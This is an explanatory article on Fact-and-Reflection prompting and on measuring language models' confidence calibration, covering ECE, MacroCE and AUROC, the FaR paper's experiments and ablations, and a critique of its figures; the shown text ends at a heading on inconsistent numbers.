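# Fact-and-Reflection (FaR) prompting and the calibration of language models' confidence

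## What does it mean for a language model's confidence to be calibrated?

A language model is calibrated when its confidence in its answers matches how often they are right. Fact-and-Reflection (FaR) prompting is meant to improve this match. In *Fact-and-Reflection (FaR) Improves Confidence Calibration of Large Language Models*, Zhao, Zhang and colleagues (2024) had the model list relevant facts and their sources, reason over them, and only then answer.

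Calibration is a property of many answers, since any single answer is either right or wrong. If a calibrated model attaches 80% confidence to each of a hundred answers, about eighty of them should be right. Finlay, Kurien and colleagues (2026) write this condition in *CALIBER* as $\Pr(\text{correct} \mid \text{confidence} = p) = p$ for every value of $p$.

Overconfidence means that confidence is on average higher than accuracy. Michael, BenShushan and colleagues (2026), in *Confidence Calibration in Large Language Models*, measured it in eleven models, using an analysis plan fixed in advance. Average confidence was 88%, and 79% of the answers were right. The gap depended heavily on difficulty. In one test the models guessed a person's age at death and estimated the chance that the guess was within a set margin. When the margin was one year, average confidence was 34.2%, while the true chance,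 from actuarial tables, was 9.6%. On easy questions most models were underconfident, so calling a model overconfident is incomplete without saying which questions it answered. *ConfidenceBench* (ffrench-Constant, Huang and colleagues, 2026) found one recent model, Claude Opus 4.6, underconfident on all four of its question types.

A confidence score helps a system decide what to do with an answer. The system can show a high-scoring answer directly and treat a low-scoring one with more care. ffrench-Constant and colleagues mention passing the question to a stronger model, asking for human review, spending more computation on it, or declining to answer, and Zhao and colleagues mention extra fact-checking. A wrong answer with a low score would get this extra care, while one scored at 95% would reach the user unchecked. This approach works only if the scores are about right on average and wrong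 answers score lower than right ones. A model can meet either condition without the other, which is why the choice of measure matters so much below.

### Three ways to get a score

A language model's answer does not arrive with one obvious confidence figure. Zhao and colleagues compare three.

Token probability uses the numbers that the model computes as it writes. A model produces text one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, and at each step it assigns a probability to every token that could come next. Zhao and colleagues take the logarithm of the probability of each token in the answer, average these logarithms, and take the exponential of the result:

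$$\text{confidence} = \exp\left(\frac{1}{L}\sum_{t=1}^{L} \log p_t\right)$$

Here $L$ is the number of tokens and $p_t$ is the probability of token $t$. A three-token answer with token probabilities of 90%, 50% and 80% scores 71%. The averaging keeps long answers from scoring low merely because they are long, but wording still affects the score. For example, "English and Creole" and "Jamaican people speak English and Creole" are the same answer to a question about Jamaica, but the extra words change the average.

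P(True) prompts the model to evaluate its own answer. The prompt gives "Possible answer:" followed by the answer, then asks "Is the possible answer: (A) True (B) False". The score is the probability that the model assigns to "A".

Verbalized confidence is a number that the model writes. After the answer, the prompt continues with "Confidence (0-1):" and the model fills in the number.

Token probability and P(True), in these forms, need access to the model's probabilities, while verbalized confidence needs only the text. Companies that sell access to their models often withhold the probabilities, as ffrench-Constant and colleagues note, and this limited the choice of models for the FaR experiments. Zhao and colleagues ran most of them on text-davinci-003, a version of GPT-3, because at the time they knew of no other model that both reasoned well enough for their questions and exposed its probabilities.

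The label "P(True)" can refer to different procedures. In *An Analysis of Training-Free Self-Reported Confidence in Language Models*, Meyer, Rossi and colleagues (2026) had no access to probabilities, so they had the model write its P(True) as a number in a second call, which makes it a form of verbalized confidence. When they kept the answers fixed and reworded only the request for a score, scores changed by 4.3 to 8.4 points on average, and between 4% and 9% of answers crossed an 80% threshold.

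The same answer can also receive different confidence scores under different prompting methods, because the score can depend on the text before the answer. Standard prompting asks the question directly. Chain-of-thought (CoT) prompting asks the model to reason step by step before it answers, here by adding "Let's think step by step:" after the question. FaR also adds text before the answer, and Zhao and colleagues keep that text in the prompt when they extract the score.

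### ECE, MacroCE and what each can miss

The usual measure is Expected Calibration Error (ECE). It groups answers into buckets by confidence, takes the gap between accuracy and average confidence in each bucket, and averages the gaps in proportion to bucket size:

$$\text{ECE} = \sum_{m=1}^{M} \frac{|B_m|}{N}\,\bigl|\text{acc}(B_m) - \text{conf}(B_m)\bigr|$$

$N$ is the number of answers, $M$ the number of buckets, and $|B_m|$ the number of answers in bucket $m$. A lower calibration error is better, and all calibration errors here are on a scale of 0 to 100.

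ECE has a known hole. A model that gives every answer the same score, equal to its overall accuracy, gets an ECE of zero, and nobody could use that score to pick out the errors. Within a bucket, too much confidence in one answer cancels too little in another. Si, Min and colleagues (2022), in *Re-Examining Calibration*, proposed MacroCE as a remedy. It drops the buckets and averages two errors, the shortfall from 100% on right answers and the excess over 0% on wrong ones:

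$$\text{MacroCE} = \frac{1}{2}\left[\frac{1}{N_p}\sum_{\text{right}} (1 - c_i) + \frac{1}{N_n}\sum_{\text{wrong}} c_i\right]$$

$c_i$ is the confidence in answer $i$, and $N_p$ and $N_n$ are the numbers of right and wrong answers. Both halves lie between 0 and 100, so MacroCE does too, but Zhao and colleagues report an average MacroCE of 106.3 for verbalized confidence. Either some of the written scores fell outside the requested range or the figure is a mistake. They left verbalized confidence out of their main comparisons because it performed worst.

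ECE and MacroCE can differ widely on the same answers. Suppose a model gives five answers at 90% confidence, of which three are right, and five at 70%, of which two are right. Accuracy in the two buckets is 60% and 40%, so each gap is 30 points and ECE is 30. For MacroCE, the right answers fall short of 100% confidence by 10, 10, 10, 30 and 30 points, an average of 18. The wrong answers exceed 0% by an average of 78 points. MacroCE is the mean of 18 and 78, which is 48.

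Subtracting 20 points from every score shrinks each bucket's gap to 10 and lowers ECE from 30 to 10. The average error rises to 38 on right answers and drops to 58 on wrong answers, so MacroCE stays at 48.

| Scores | Mean confidence, right answers | Mean confidence, wrong answers | ECE | MacroCE | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| As given | 82 | 78 | 30 | 48 | 0.60 |
| All 20 points lower | 62 | 58 | 10 | 48 | 0.60 |
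| 50% for every answer | 50 | 50 | 0 | 50 | 0.50 |

The reason is a short piece of algebra, worked out here from the definition rather than taken from Si and colleagues. Write $\bar{c}_R$ for the mean confidence on right answers and $\bar{c}_W$ for the mean on wrong ones. Then

$$\text{MacroCE} = \frac{1}{2}\bigl[(1 - \bar{c}_R) + \bar{c}_W\bigr] = \frac{1}{2}\bigl[1 - (\bar{c}_R - \bar{c}_W)\bigr]$$

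MacroCE depends only on the gap between the mean confidence on right answers and the mean confidence on wrong ones. In the example the gap is 4 points, so MacroCE is half of 100 − 4, or 48. Subtracting the same amount from every score leaves the gap unchanged, as long as no score hits zero. Reducing every score by the same proportion shrinks the gap, so halving the scores in the example lowers ECE to 10 but raises MacroCE to 49. A prompt can therefore improve ECE just by making an overconfident model more cautious on every answer, but it has to widen the gap to improve MacroCE.

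Si and colleagues remark that when accuracy is very low, reducing confidence on all answers would lower ECE but not MacroCE. They also tested a baseline that gives every answer the same score. On the Natural Questions dataset, it had an ECE of 2.0, the best in the comparison, and a MacroCE of 50.0, which is what the formula gives for a gap of zero. In one set-up on the same dataset, temperature scaling, a standard correction that adjusts all scores with a single parameter, cut ECE from 27.1 to 4.0 but MacroCE only from 43.6 to 42.5.

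Si and colleagues then asked twenty people to judge whether a system's answers were correct, with different confidence scores on display. People did somewhat better with scores from the researchers' own method (ECE 33.1, MacroCE 31.7) than with temperature-scaled scores (ECE 4.7, MacroCE 42.5). Their F1, which accounts for both right answers rejected and wrong answers accepted, was 0.58 with the first and 0.54 with the second. With five people per condition, this is modest support for the idea that separation is what users need.

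MacroCE also has a flaw: it can penalize a perfectly calibrated model, because it reaches zero only if every right answer gets 100% confidence and every wrong one gets 0%. If a model gives ten answers at 90% confidence and nine are right, and ten at 60% and six are right, its calibration is perfect and its ECE is 0, but its MacroCE is 44. Si and colleagues concede that some applications need a middling score to convey real uncertainty. A low MacroCE shows that confidence separates right answers from wrong ones, but it is probably best not to read it as calibration in the strict sense.

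AUROC also measures separation, but by rank. It is the probability that a randomly chosen right answer has a higher score than a randomly chosen wrong one, with ties counting half, so 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. Any change that preserves the order of the scores does not affect it. Recent values vary widely with the task. On 99 trivia questions, Meyer and colleagues found AUROCs of 0.956 and 0.937 for the verbalized confidence of two current models, DeepSeek Flash and Claude Sonnet 5, although the models made only nine and eight errors respectively. Khaitan, Ortega and colleagues (2026), in *Does a Frontier Large Language Model Know What It Can Solve?*, had ChatGPT 5.6 Sol Ultra estimate its chances of settling open conjectures in geometry before it tried, and got an AUROC of 0.714. *Which Answer Did the Seventeen-Year-Old Write?* (2026) describes a narrow test on authors' ages in which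 the stated confidence of five of six frontier models either carried no information about correctness or tended to be higher for wrong answers.

### Why ECE misleads on small samples

ECE is also noisy when a test has few questions, and the noise pushes it upwards. Suppose a perfectly calibrated model gives ten answers at exactly 70% confidence. Seven should be right, but the chance of exactly seven is only 27%. With six or eight right, the bucket shows an error of 10 points; with five or nine, 20. Weighting every possible outcome by its probability gives the error to expect:

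$$\frac{1}{10}\sum_{k=0}^{10} \binom{10}{k}\, 0.7^{k}\, 0.3^{10-k}\, |k - 7| \approx 0.112$$

Even for a perfectly calibrated model, the expected gap between confidence and accuracy in a bucket of ten answers at 70% confidence is 11.2 percentage points. The expected gap is 7.0 points at 90% confidence and 12.3 at 50%. With a hundred answers at 70%, it drops to about 3.7 points. Expected calibration error (ECE) uses absolute gaps, so a bucket where accuracy happens to exceed confidence does not offset one where it falls short.

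These numbers are realistic for FaR, since the original experiments used 229 questions from one dataset and 100 from another. If the answers to the smaller set were spread evenly over ten buckets, each bucket would hold ten. In practice, scores tend to cluster at the high end, which makes the effect milder.

Roelofs, Cain and colleagues (2020), in *Mitigating Bias in Calibration Error Estimation*, showed the same thing by simulation. They drew 200 answers from a perfectly calibrated model, sorted them into 15 buckets, and repeated this a million times. The measured error was consistently large, though they squared the gaps, so their values are not directly comparable with the ones above. They also found that the bias is worst when the model is perfectly calibrated, so comparisons between prompting methods will tend to understate the lead of a well-calibrated method. *V-ECE* (2026) likewise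 notes that noise keeps ECE above zero even for a perfectly calibrated model.

For a badly calibrated model, random scatter in the ECE estimate matters more than bias. *The Confidence Trap* (2026) reports ECE for an 8-billion-parameter DeepSeek model on random subsets of one dataset. Average ECE fell only slightly, from 26.3 with 50 items to 24.0 with 500, while the standard deviation fell from 3.8 to 0.8. The larger subsets overlap heavily, so 0.8 understates the scatter. With 100 items the standard deviation was 2.6, so a lead of two or three points on a hundred questions is weak evidence by itself.

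Faulty marking can also distort ECE, because a correct, high-confidence answer that is marked wrong looks like overconfidence. Zhao and colleagues count an answer as right only if it matches a listed answer after minor clean-up. Meyer and colleagues started with a similar rule, then checked by hand every answer it had marked wrong. This raised measured accuracy from 86% to 90.9% for one model and from 88% to 91.9% for the other.

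## How does FaR work, and what does it change in the model's answers?

FaR replaces a single question with four prompts and keeps each reply in the context for the next prompt. Zhao and colleagues illustrate the method by asking what Jamaican people speak.

FaR first prompts the model for the facts needed to answer the question. The model lists two: Jamaicans typically speak English, and Jamaican Creole, or Patois, is also common. When prompted for the sources of these facts, the model names a web page from the language-learning company Babbel and the Wikipedia article on Jamaican Creole. When prompted for its reasoning, it writes that there are two languages. The last prompt, "Therefore, choose a final answer", produces "English and Creole".

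"Reflection" in the method's name refers to the reasoning over the listed facts. No prompt asks the model to review an answer it has already given.

In chain-of-thought prompting, the model draws its answer $A$ from a distribution that depends on the question $Q$ and on a stretch of reasoning $T$ that it has just written. FaR divides this stretch into facts $T_f$, with their sources, and reflection $T_r$:

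$$\text{chain-of-thought: } A \sim p(A \mid Q, T) \qquad\qquad \text{FaR: } A \sim p(A \mid Q, T_f, T_r)$$

Formally, FaR differs only slightly from chain-of-thought prompting, because $T_f$ and $T_r$ together are one possible $T$. A chain of thought might list the facts before drawing any conclusion, but FaR makes the model do so every time.

All this text is still in the prompt when the researchers take the confidence score, so token probability measures how likely the answer is given the facts that the model listed. It does not measure how sure the model is of those facts. The probability of an answer to the bare question is an average over everything the model might have written on the way:

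$$p(A \mid Q) = \sum_{T} p(T \mid Q)\, p(A \mid Q, T)$$

FaR uses only one term of this sum. If the model happens to list a false fact that settles the question, the answer can get a high score even though another run would have listed a different fact and reached a different answer.

The extra steps also take more computation. Zhao and colleagues capped outputs at 120 tokens by default, so FaR's four prompts can produce up to 480 tokens, compared with 120 for a direct question. FaR was also slightly less accurate than chain-of-thought (64.0% against 67.2%), a loss they call a kind of "calibration tax". It was still more accurate than standard prompting, which scored 60.3%.

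### The anchoring argument

The motive for separating facts from reasoning comes from the psychology of anchoring, the tendency of an estimate to stay close to a starting value, even an arbitrary one. In *Overconfidence in Estimation*, Block and Harper (1991) describe a classic experiment by Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman. People watched a wheel of fortune stop at a number and then estimated what percentage of United Nations members were African countries. The median estimate was 25% when the wheel stopped at 10 and 45% when it stopped at 65.

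Zhao and colleagues suspect that something similar happens in chain-of-thought prompting. A model that reasons as it recalls may build on the first fact it produces, and a phrase such as "from the steps we can conclude that" may then make a wrong answer look certain. Listing several facts before any reasoning should reduce the influence of the first one. They cite two papers for this remedy, one by Block and Harper and the other *Countering the anchoring and adjustment bias with decision support systems* by George, Duffy and Ahuja (2000), but neither supports it.

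Block and Harper asked people for ranges that were as likely to contain the true value as to miss it. For unfamiliar quantities, such as the area of Singapore, only about 35% of the ranges contained the true value, when 50% should have. Among people who first wrote down their own best guess, 42% to 47% did. Other participants received someone else's guess as an anchor. Their estimates shifted towards it, but they were no more overconfident than people who had no anchor.

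In a later experiment, forming a guess without writing it down made no difference. Block and Harper suggest that having to write down a number makes people notice how little they know. People who had written one down rated their ability to estimate the quantities at 3.5 out of 10, compared with 4.3 for people without an anchor and 5.1 for those who had seen another person's guess.

So the remedy that worked was to commit to an answer first, while FaR leaves the answer until last. There is a looser parallel, since writing out what one knows may expose the gaps, but that argument is separate from the one about anchoring. The original result is also contested. Bruza, Welsh and colleagues call the evidence mixed in *Does anchoring cause overconfidence only in experts?* and cite a 2008 study in which an initial estimate led to narrower ranges.

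George, Duffy and Ahuja tested software designed to protect decision-makers from anchoring, and the bias persisted. This supports the claim that anchoring is hard to remove.

Language models do show anchoring. *Understanding the Anchoring Effect of LLM with Synthetic Data* (2025) reports that none of the remedies tested removed it and that reasoning reduced it most. This fits poorly with the theory that the problem is reasoning too early, although the result does not separate early reasoning from late. A direct test would shuffle the listed facts and check whether the answer follows whichever comes first. The FaR experiments did not include this test, so anchoring is a plausible reason for the design but has not been shown to explain why it works.

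### Asking for sources

FaR's request for sources comes from *According to* (Weller, Marone and colleagues, 2023), which added instructions such as "Answer according to Wikipedia" to questions and measured how much of the output appeared word for word in Wikipedia. The best instruction raised this overlap by 5% to 105%, depending on the model. For text-davinci-003, the model used in most of the FaR experiments, overlap rose by about 15%, and scores on the questions also improved. In samples checked by hand, 20% of the answers with the least overlap contained fabrication, compared with 6% of those with the most.

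Zhao and colleagues drew on Weller and colleagues' work for the idea that trustworthy sources might steady the model's reasoning. Weller and colleagues name the source in the request, where it can influence which facts the model produces. FaR instead asks for sources after the model has stated the facts, so they can affect only the reasoning and the answer. Weller and colleagues also measured quotation, so their results are not direct evidence about calibration.

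A model can easily cite a reputable source for a claim it did not get from that source. In the published examples, the sources include Homer's *Hymn to Demeter*, *Rolling Stone* interviews and the Mayo Clinic, which the model describes as reputable. Zhao and colleagues warn that generating sources from facts may produce inaccurate sources, and they leave the link between a source's accuracy and calibration to future work. Their ablation, a test that removes one component at a time, supports asking the model for sources, but it cannot show whether real sources help more than invented ones.

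### Lower scores and more hedged answers

Asking for facts does not by itself make a model more cautious. In the example that opens the FaR paper, GPT-3.5's verbalized confidence goes up when the model first lists the facts it relies on. The example is a single question and covers only part of the method, but it fits the paper's broader observation that every prompting method Zhao and colleagues examined before FaR produced more overconfidence than standard prompting.

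The full sequence of FaR prompts lowers the model's confidence relative to chain-of-thought. Zhao and colleagues plotted the distribution of scores for token probability, P(True) and verbalized confidence, and FaR flattened the peak at the high end and shifted scores downwards in all three. The scores were still too high on average, especially for verbalized confidence. Chain-of-thought had raised confidence, so part of the drop may just undo that increase.

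Zhao and colleagues attribute the improvement to the concerns the model expresses. Under FaR, it more often remarks that evidence is lacking or that the answer depends on a condition. When asked whether a person with celiac disease should avoid spaghetti, the model answered "False" and added that it depends on the ingredients. When asked whether the musician Post Malone fears needles, it correctly answered "False" but noted that there was not yet enough evidence.

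Such remarks appeared in 8.8% of FaR answers and 3.9% of chain-of-thought answers. When the researchers dropped the instruction to choose one answer, the share under FaR rose to 59.2%. The wording of the last prompt evidently has a large effect on this share, perhaps larger than that of the steps before it.

| | Answers with a concern | Accuracy with a concern | Accuracy without |
|---|---|---|---|
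| FaR | 8.8% | 25% | 67.0% |
| Chain-of-thought | 3.9% | 60.2% | 69.9% |

A concern is therefore a strong sign of a wrong answer under FaR, but a weak one under chain-of-thought. However, these figures imply that only about 18% of FaR's wrong answers came with a concern.

The same arithmetic makes it doubtful that concerns are the main reason for the better calibration. Confidence was on average 13.2% lower in answers with a concern. If FaR adds concerns to another 4.9% of answers and each lowers the score by 13.2 points, average confidence falls by less than one point, but FaR's ECE was about seven points below that of chain-of-thought. Something else must have lowered the scores on answers without a concern.

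The larger of the two question sets, StrategyQA, consists of yes/no questions that require combining several facts, and the smaller, Web Questions, consists of short factual questions. All four hedged answers that the paper prints are to yes/no questions, where guessing would be right about half the time. If most of the hedged answers were to yes/no questions, their 25% accuracy is well below chance, and the difficulty of the questions alone would not explain it.

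Exact-match scoring could explain some of the low accuracy among hedged answers. When asked whether an owl monkey would enjoy a strawberry, the model replied that it could not answer with current evidence. Exact-match scoring counts this reply as an error, even if the model would have answered correctly when pressed. If a third of the hedged answers were refusals like this one, accuracy among the rest would be 37.5%.

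The samples are also small. If the percentages refer to all 329 questions, FaR produced about 29 answers with a concern and chain-of-thought about 13. A 95% confidence interval for FaR's accuracy on 29 questions runs from roughly 12% to 42%, still clearly below 67%. For chain-of-thought, 13 answers are too few to support much of a conclusion. They also cannot be 60.2% right, since that percentage requires at least 83 answers, so the figure is probably an average over datasets or repeated runs.

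Hedging may also lower the token probability of an answer without changing the model's confidence in it. This is an inference that the paper does not test. Suppose the model gives "False" a probability of 90% and then adds an eight-token remark whose tokens average 60%, because there are many ways to phrase a doubt. The score for the whole answer drops to 63%, although the probability of "False" has not changed. Zhao and colleagues used token probability to compare confidence with and without concerns, so some of the 13.2% difference may come from the extra words. P(True) would be less affected because it uses the probability of a single option.

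### Do concerns show when to look something up?

If a concern indicates that the model cannot answer a question from memory, the concern could trigger a search. Zhao and colleagues simulated this by adding outside knowledge to the prompt for questions on which the model had expressed a concern. Accuracy improved by 68.0%, compared with 15.0% when they gave the same help on an equal number of randomly chosen questions.

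The paper does not specify whether these gains are relative or in percentage points, and the interpretation of the test depends on which they are. Accuracy started at 25% on the questions with concerns. The random questions should have started near FaR's overall accuracy of 64%, which left much less room for improvement. The table shows the results under both readings, including the share of errors that the added knowledge removed.

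| If the gains are | Accuracy, questions with concerns | Accuracy, random questions | Errors removed, with concerns | Errors removed, random |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| percentage points | 25% to 93% | 64% to 79% | 91% | 42% |
| relative | 25% to 42% | 64% to 74% | 23% | 27% |

On the first reading, outside knowledge is unusually good at fixing the model's errors on questions where it expresses a concern. On the relative reading, the knowledge removed about the same share of errors from those questions as from random ones, and the gains differ only because accuracy started lower on the questions with concerns. The relative reading is more likely, because the paper's headline reductions in calibration error are relative. Concerns would still be somewhat useful for choosing which questions to look up, since each lookup would raise accuracy by about 17 points on a question with a concern and 10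 on a random one.

Refusals also complicate this result, because a model that first declines to answer and then picks yes or no when given more text will sometimes be right by luck, even if that text is useless.

The added text was useful. It came from *Thrust* (Zhao, Zhang and colleagues, 2023), an earlier paper by some of the same researchers, which pairs each StrategyQA question with facts that people wrote for it. For the question of whether Aristotle used a laptop, one such fact is that the first laptop dates from 1980. There, a three-billion-parameter model scored 64.1% when a random quarter of the questions came with their facts, 70.5% when half did, and 77.0% when three quarters did. At that rate, supplying the facts for every question would raise the score by about 26 points over supplying none.

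Only the Web Questions items came with real search results, which were Wikipedia paragraphs. A working system would have to find its own evidence, and *Thrust* notes that one of the best retrieval programs of the time failed to include the right document in its top five results for 31.1% of queries on a standard dataset. The FaR test is better evidence about which questions benefit from good facts than about how well search would supply them.

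More recent systems use numerical scores to make this decision. In *Fact-Checking with Large Language Models via Probabilistic Certainty and Consistency*, Wang, Khalid and colleagues (2026) compute two scores for each claim. The first is based on the gap between the probabilities that the model gives to "True" and "False". For the second, the model writes explanations assuming the claim is true, then assuming it is false, and a separate program measures how far they contradict each other. If the verdict is confident and the explanations are consistent, the system answers from memory. If the verdict is confident but the explanations contradict each other, the system searches on the disputed point. If the verdict is uncertain but the explanations are consistent, the model works out what information is missing and searches for it. If the verdict is uncertain and the explanations contradict each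 other, the system runs a longer search in several rounds.

Combining the two scores gave better calibration than verbalized confidence. On a set of scientific claims, it reduced ECE for Gemini 2.5 Pro from 23.5 to 12.9. Wang and colleagues also compared their system with FIRE, an earlier fact-checker that uses verbalized confidence to decide when to search. With GPT-4o on the hardest reasoning dataset, their system's F1 score for detecting false claims was 0.76, compared with 0.66 for FIRE, although FIRE scored higher with a few other combinations of model and dataset. The new system also searches differently, so the improvement can't be attributed to the confidence scores alone. The system can send even a confidently stated answer for checking, which is relevant to FaR because most of its errors were in answers that expressed no concern.

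## How much did FaR reduce calibration error in the original experiments?

FaR lowered text-davinci-003's ECE from 30.3 with standard prompting to 22.8, and its MacroCE from 54.6 to 47.0. Zhao and colleagues used 229 questions from StrategyQA and 100 from Web Questions and weighted the two datasets equally, so each Web Questions question counts more than twice as much as each StrategyQA question. They set the temperature, which controls how randomly a model picks each token, to 1.2, which is high enough that a second run would produce some different answers.

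The comparison covers eight baselines. Two of them are standard prompting and chain-of-thought. The other six are:

- Knowledge prompting: the model generates some knowledge about the question, then answers.
- Knowledge+Explain: the same, except that the last prompt is "Explain and Answer:" instead of "Answer:".
- Self-Ask: the model decides whether it needs follow-up questions, writes and answers them, then answers the original question.
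- Self-Ask (aggregate): the same, except that the model answers all the follow-up questions in one go.
- Self-consistency: the model answers ten times at a temperature of 0.7, and the most common answer wins.
- Pseudo-Tree-of-Thought: the model writes a discussion among several imagined experts before it settles on an answer.

Each headline figure is the average of two calibration errors, one for token probability and one for P(True). Zhao and colleagues dropped verbalized confidence after it did worst across the baselines, with an average ECE of 42.7. ECE alone gave little reason to drop it, since P(True) averaged 41.3. Token probability had a much lower average of 27.3.

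| Method | Accuracy | ECE, token probability | ECE, P(True) | ECE, average | MacroCE, average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 60.3 | 25.5 | 35.1 | 30.3 | 54.6 |
| Knowledge | 69.9 | 27.8 | 38.1 | 33.0 | 73.9 |
| Knowledge+Explain | 65.1 | 18.9 | 35.4 | 27.1 | 64.5 |
| Chain-of-thought | 67.2 | 25.0 | 34.3 | 29.6 | 62.3 |
| Self-Ask | 60.7 | 17.6 | 35.3 | 26.4 | 66.6 |
| Self-Ask (aggregate) | 60.4 | 17.0 | 35.0 | 26.0 | 66.0 |
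| Self-consistency | 63.3 | 35.9 | 33.5 | 34.7 | 67.6 |
| Pseudo-Tree-of-Thought | 58.5 | 23.4 | 42.7 | 33.0 | 73.5 |
| FaR | 64.0 | 13.9 | 31.6 | 22.8 | 47.0 |

FaR reduced ECE from 30.3 with standard prompting to 22.8, a cut of about 25%, although the figure in the abstract is 23.5%. The paper's figure for the reduction in MacroCE, 13.9%, matches the table. However, standard prompting is a weak baseline on ECE. FaR's ECE is only about 12% lower than the 26.0 of the best baseline, Self-Ask (aggregate).

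Zhao and colleagues give no error bars, but the sampling error can be roughly estimated from the number of questions. If a model is overconfident at every confidence level, its ECE varies from sample to sample about as much as its accuracy does. For these two datasets, the standard error is then about 2.9 points for each method, and about 4.1 for the difference between two methods if their errors are independent. The standard error of the difference is probably smaller than that, because both methods answered the same questions. FaR's ECE was 7.5 points lower than standard prompting's, nearly twice the 4.1-point standard error, so that difference is probably real. It was only 3.2 points lower than Self-Ask (aggregate)'s, which is less than one standard error and could easily be due to chance.

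### Where the improvement comes from

Most of the improvement came when confidence was measured by token probability, where FaR cut ECE by 45%, from 25.5 to 13.9. Under P(True), ECE fell by 10%, from 35.1 to 31.6. MacroCE fell from 67.8 to 52.9 under token probability, but only from 41.5 to 41.0 under P(True). FaR therefore did almost nothing to help P(True) separate right answers from wrong ones.

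FaR's answers were also more accurate than those from standard prompting, and higher accuracy lowers the ECE of an overconfident model even if its confidence stays the same. When confidence exceeds accuracy in every bucket, ECE is just the difference between the two averages, so average confidence can be recovered from the published figures:

$$\text{ECE} = \overline{\text{conf}} - \text{acc} \quad\Rightarrow\quad \overline{\text{conf}} = \text{acc} + \text{ECE}$$

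For P(True), this gives an average confidence of 95.4% under standard prompting and 95.6% under FaR. Confidence did not fall, so the whole improvement comes from higher accuracy. For token probability, average confidence drops from 85.8% to 77.9%, so about two thirds of the improvement comes from lower confidence and one third from higher accuracy. Average confidence under Self-Ask (aggregate) is 77.4%, almost the same as under FaR, so by this estimate FaR's lead over the best baseline comes from higher accuracy.

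Zhao and colleagues don't make this calculation, which is based on the table, and its assumption can't hold for every method. Knowledge prompting was right 69.9% of the time, so overconfidence could account for at most 30.1 points of its ECE, yet its ECE under P(True) was 38.1. Some groups of answers must therefore have had scores that were too low. The ECEs of Chain-of-thought, Knowledge+Explain and Pseudo-Tree-of-Thought also exceed their limits, by smaller margins. Accuracy would be enough to explain FaR's improvement under P(True), but it hasn't been shown to be the cause.

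The accuracy gain may itself be due to chance. *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (2024) recommends reporting a standard error and the number of questions beside every score. The usual formula gives each accuracy in the table the standard error of 2.9 points mentioned above, so a rise of 3.7 points would not be unusual by chance. Even 2.9 may be too low, since Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025) argue in *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals* that this kind of formula usually makes error bars too narrow on benchmarks with fewer than a few hundred questions.

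Chain-of-thought and both versions of Knowledge prompting were more accurate than FaR. Zhao and colleagues suggest that this "calibration tax" arises because the fixed steps leave the model less freedom in its reasoning and because the model tends to give conservative answers. Switching from Knowledge prompting to FaR would lower ECE by 10.2 points but also lower accuracy by 5.9 points. That could be worthwhile for a system that sends doubtful answers to a person, provided that correct answers also tend to get higher confidence scores than wrong ones. It could be a poor trade if the system shows every answer regardless of confidence.

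### Which steps matter?

Zhao and colleagues tested four variants of FaR on the same questions. Three leave out one or two steps, and one ends with "Explain and Answer:".

| Variant | ECE | MacroCE |
|---|---|---|
| Facts only | 26.4 | 72.3 |
| Facts and sources | 29.5 | 70.5 |
| Facts and reflection | 28.4 | 60.5 |
| All steps, with an explanation requested at the end | 27.4 | 71.7 |
| All steps (FaR) | 22.8 | 47.0 |

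Adding only sources or only reflection to the facts raised ECE, by 3.1 and 2.0 points respectively, while adding both lowered it by 3.6 points. Zhao and colleagues conclude that every component is important. The full method had the lowest error of the four variants on both measures, but the argument about anchoring gives no reason to expect reflection to raise ECE unless the model has also named its sources. Each comparison has a scatter of up to about four points, so much of this pattern may be noise. The MacroCE results are easier to interpret because each step reduced the error, and reflection reduced it more than sources did. Even so, all four variants had a higher MacroCE than standard prompting.

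The facts-only variant is also close to Knowledge prompting. Before the model answers, the facts-only variant asks it which facts are needed to answer the question, while Knowledge prompting asks it for some knowledge about the question. Yet ECE was 26.4 with the facts-only variant and 33.0 with Knowledge prompting. This change of wording made almost as much difference as switching from standard prompting to FaR. Asking for an explanation had similarly inconsistent effects, lowering ECE by 5.9 points in Knowledge prompting and raising it by 4.6 in FaR.

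Choosing the design on one set of questions and measuring it on another would be safer, but Zhao and colleagues describe no separate set. If they picked the final version because it did best on these 329 questions, its score is somewhat better than it would be on new questions.

### Human-written facts and longer prompts

If listing facts helps calibration, accurate facts should help at least as much as the model's own. Zhao and colleagues tested this with StrategyQA's human-written facts. They did not ask the model for sources, and they measured confidence only by token probability. ECE was 25.5 under standard prompting, 14.8 with the human-written facts, and 13.6 when the model also reflected on them.

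The drop is large, but higher accuracy could explain much of it here too. Correct facts make many of these questions easy (in *Thrust*, they sharply raised a small model's score), and Zhao and colleagues do not report how many answers were right in this test. Reflection lowered the error by a further 1.2 points, which is too little to count as a finding.

The starting figure of 25.5 is supposed to be for StrategyQA alone, but it is identical to the standard-prompting result for both datasets combined. This may be a coincidence, but if the number was carried over from the combined results, the test compares results from different sets of questions.

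FaR puts more text before the final question than some other methods do, and longer prompts might affect confidence regardless of their content. To check this, Zhao and colleagues also varied the length of the final prompt for FaR and chain-of-thought. FaR had the lower ECE at every length on both datasets, and longer prompts did not always reduce the error. Length alone is therefore unlikely to explain FaR's lead over chain-of-thought. The check did not include Self-Ask, whose results were closer to FaR's.

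The researchers also gave standard prompting more worked examples, which lowered ECE but not MacroCE. They suggest that examples make the model steadier on questions it can answer, but may only raise its confidence on questions it can't.

### Results on three open models

The revised paper adds tests of three open models with 13 billion parameters each. These tests used StrategyQA questions, measured confidence by token probability, and compared FaR only with standard prompting.

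| Model | ECE, standard | ECE, FaR | MacroCE, standard | MacroCE, FaR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vicuna | 19.4 | 11.1 | 35.5 | 33.9 |
| Baichuan-2 | 17.1 | 10.1 | 64.3 | 48.4 |
| Llama-2 | 19.3 | 15.4 | 71.9 | 54.2 |

FaR lowered both errors on Vicuna, Baichuan-2 and Llama-2, which is probably the paper's best evidence that the effect is not limited to GPT-3. The ECE reductions for Vicuna (43%) and Baichuan-2 (41%) are larger than random variation would likely produce. The 20% reduction for Llama-2 is less certain.

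These results don't show whether FaR's particular steps caused the reductions. On GPT-3, Self-Ask (aggregate) had already cut the ECE of token probability from 25.5 to 17.0, so a method can beat standard prompting on this score without listing facts or sources. The results also omit accuracy, so they don't show how much of each reduction came from better answers. The test did not include P(True), where FaR had done little for GPT-3.

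All the questions in the paper are in English and have short answers. Zhao and colleagues point out that open-ended tasks, such as writing a program, would need measures other than simple accuracy. They also treat the model as a black box and leave its internal workings to later research.

### Figures that do not add up

Some of the published numbers contradict each other. The checks below are arithmetic on those numbers and do not come from the paper.

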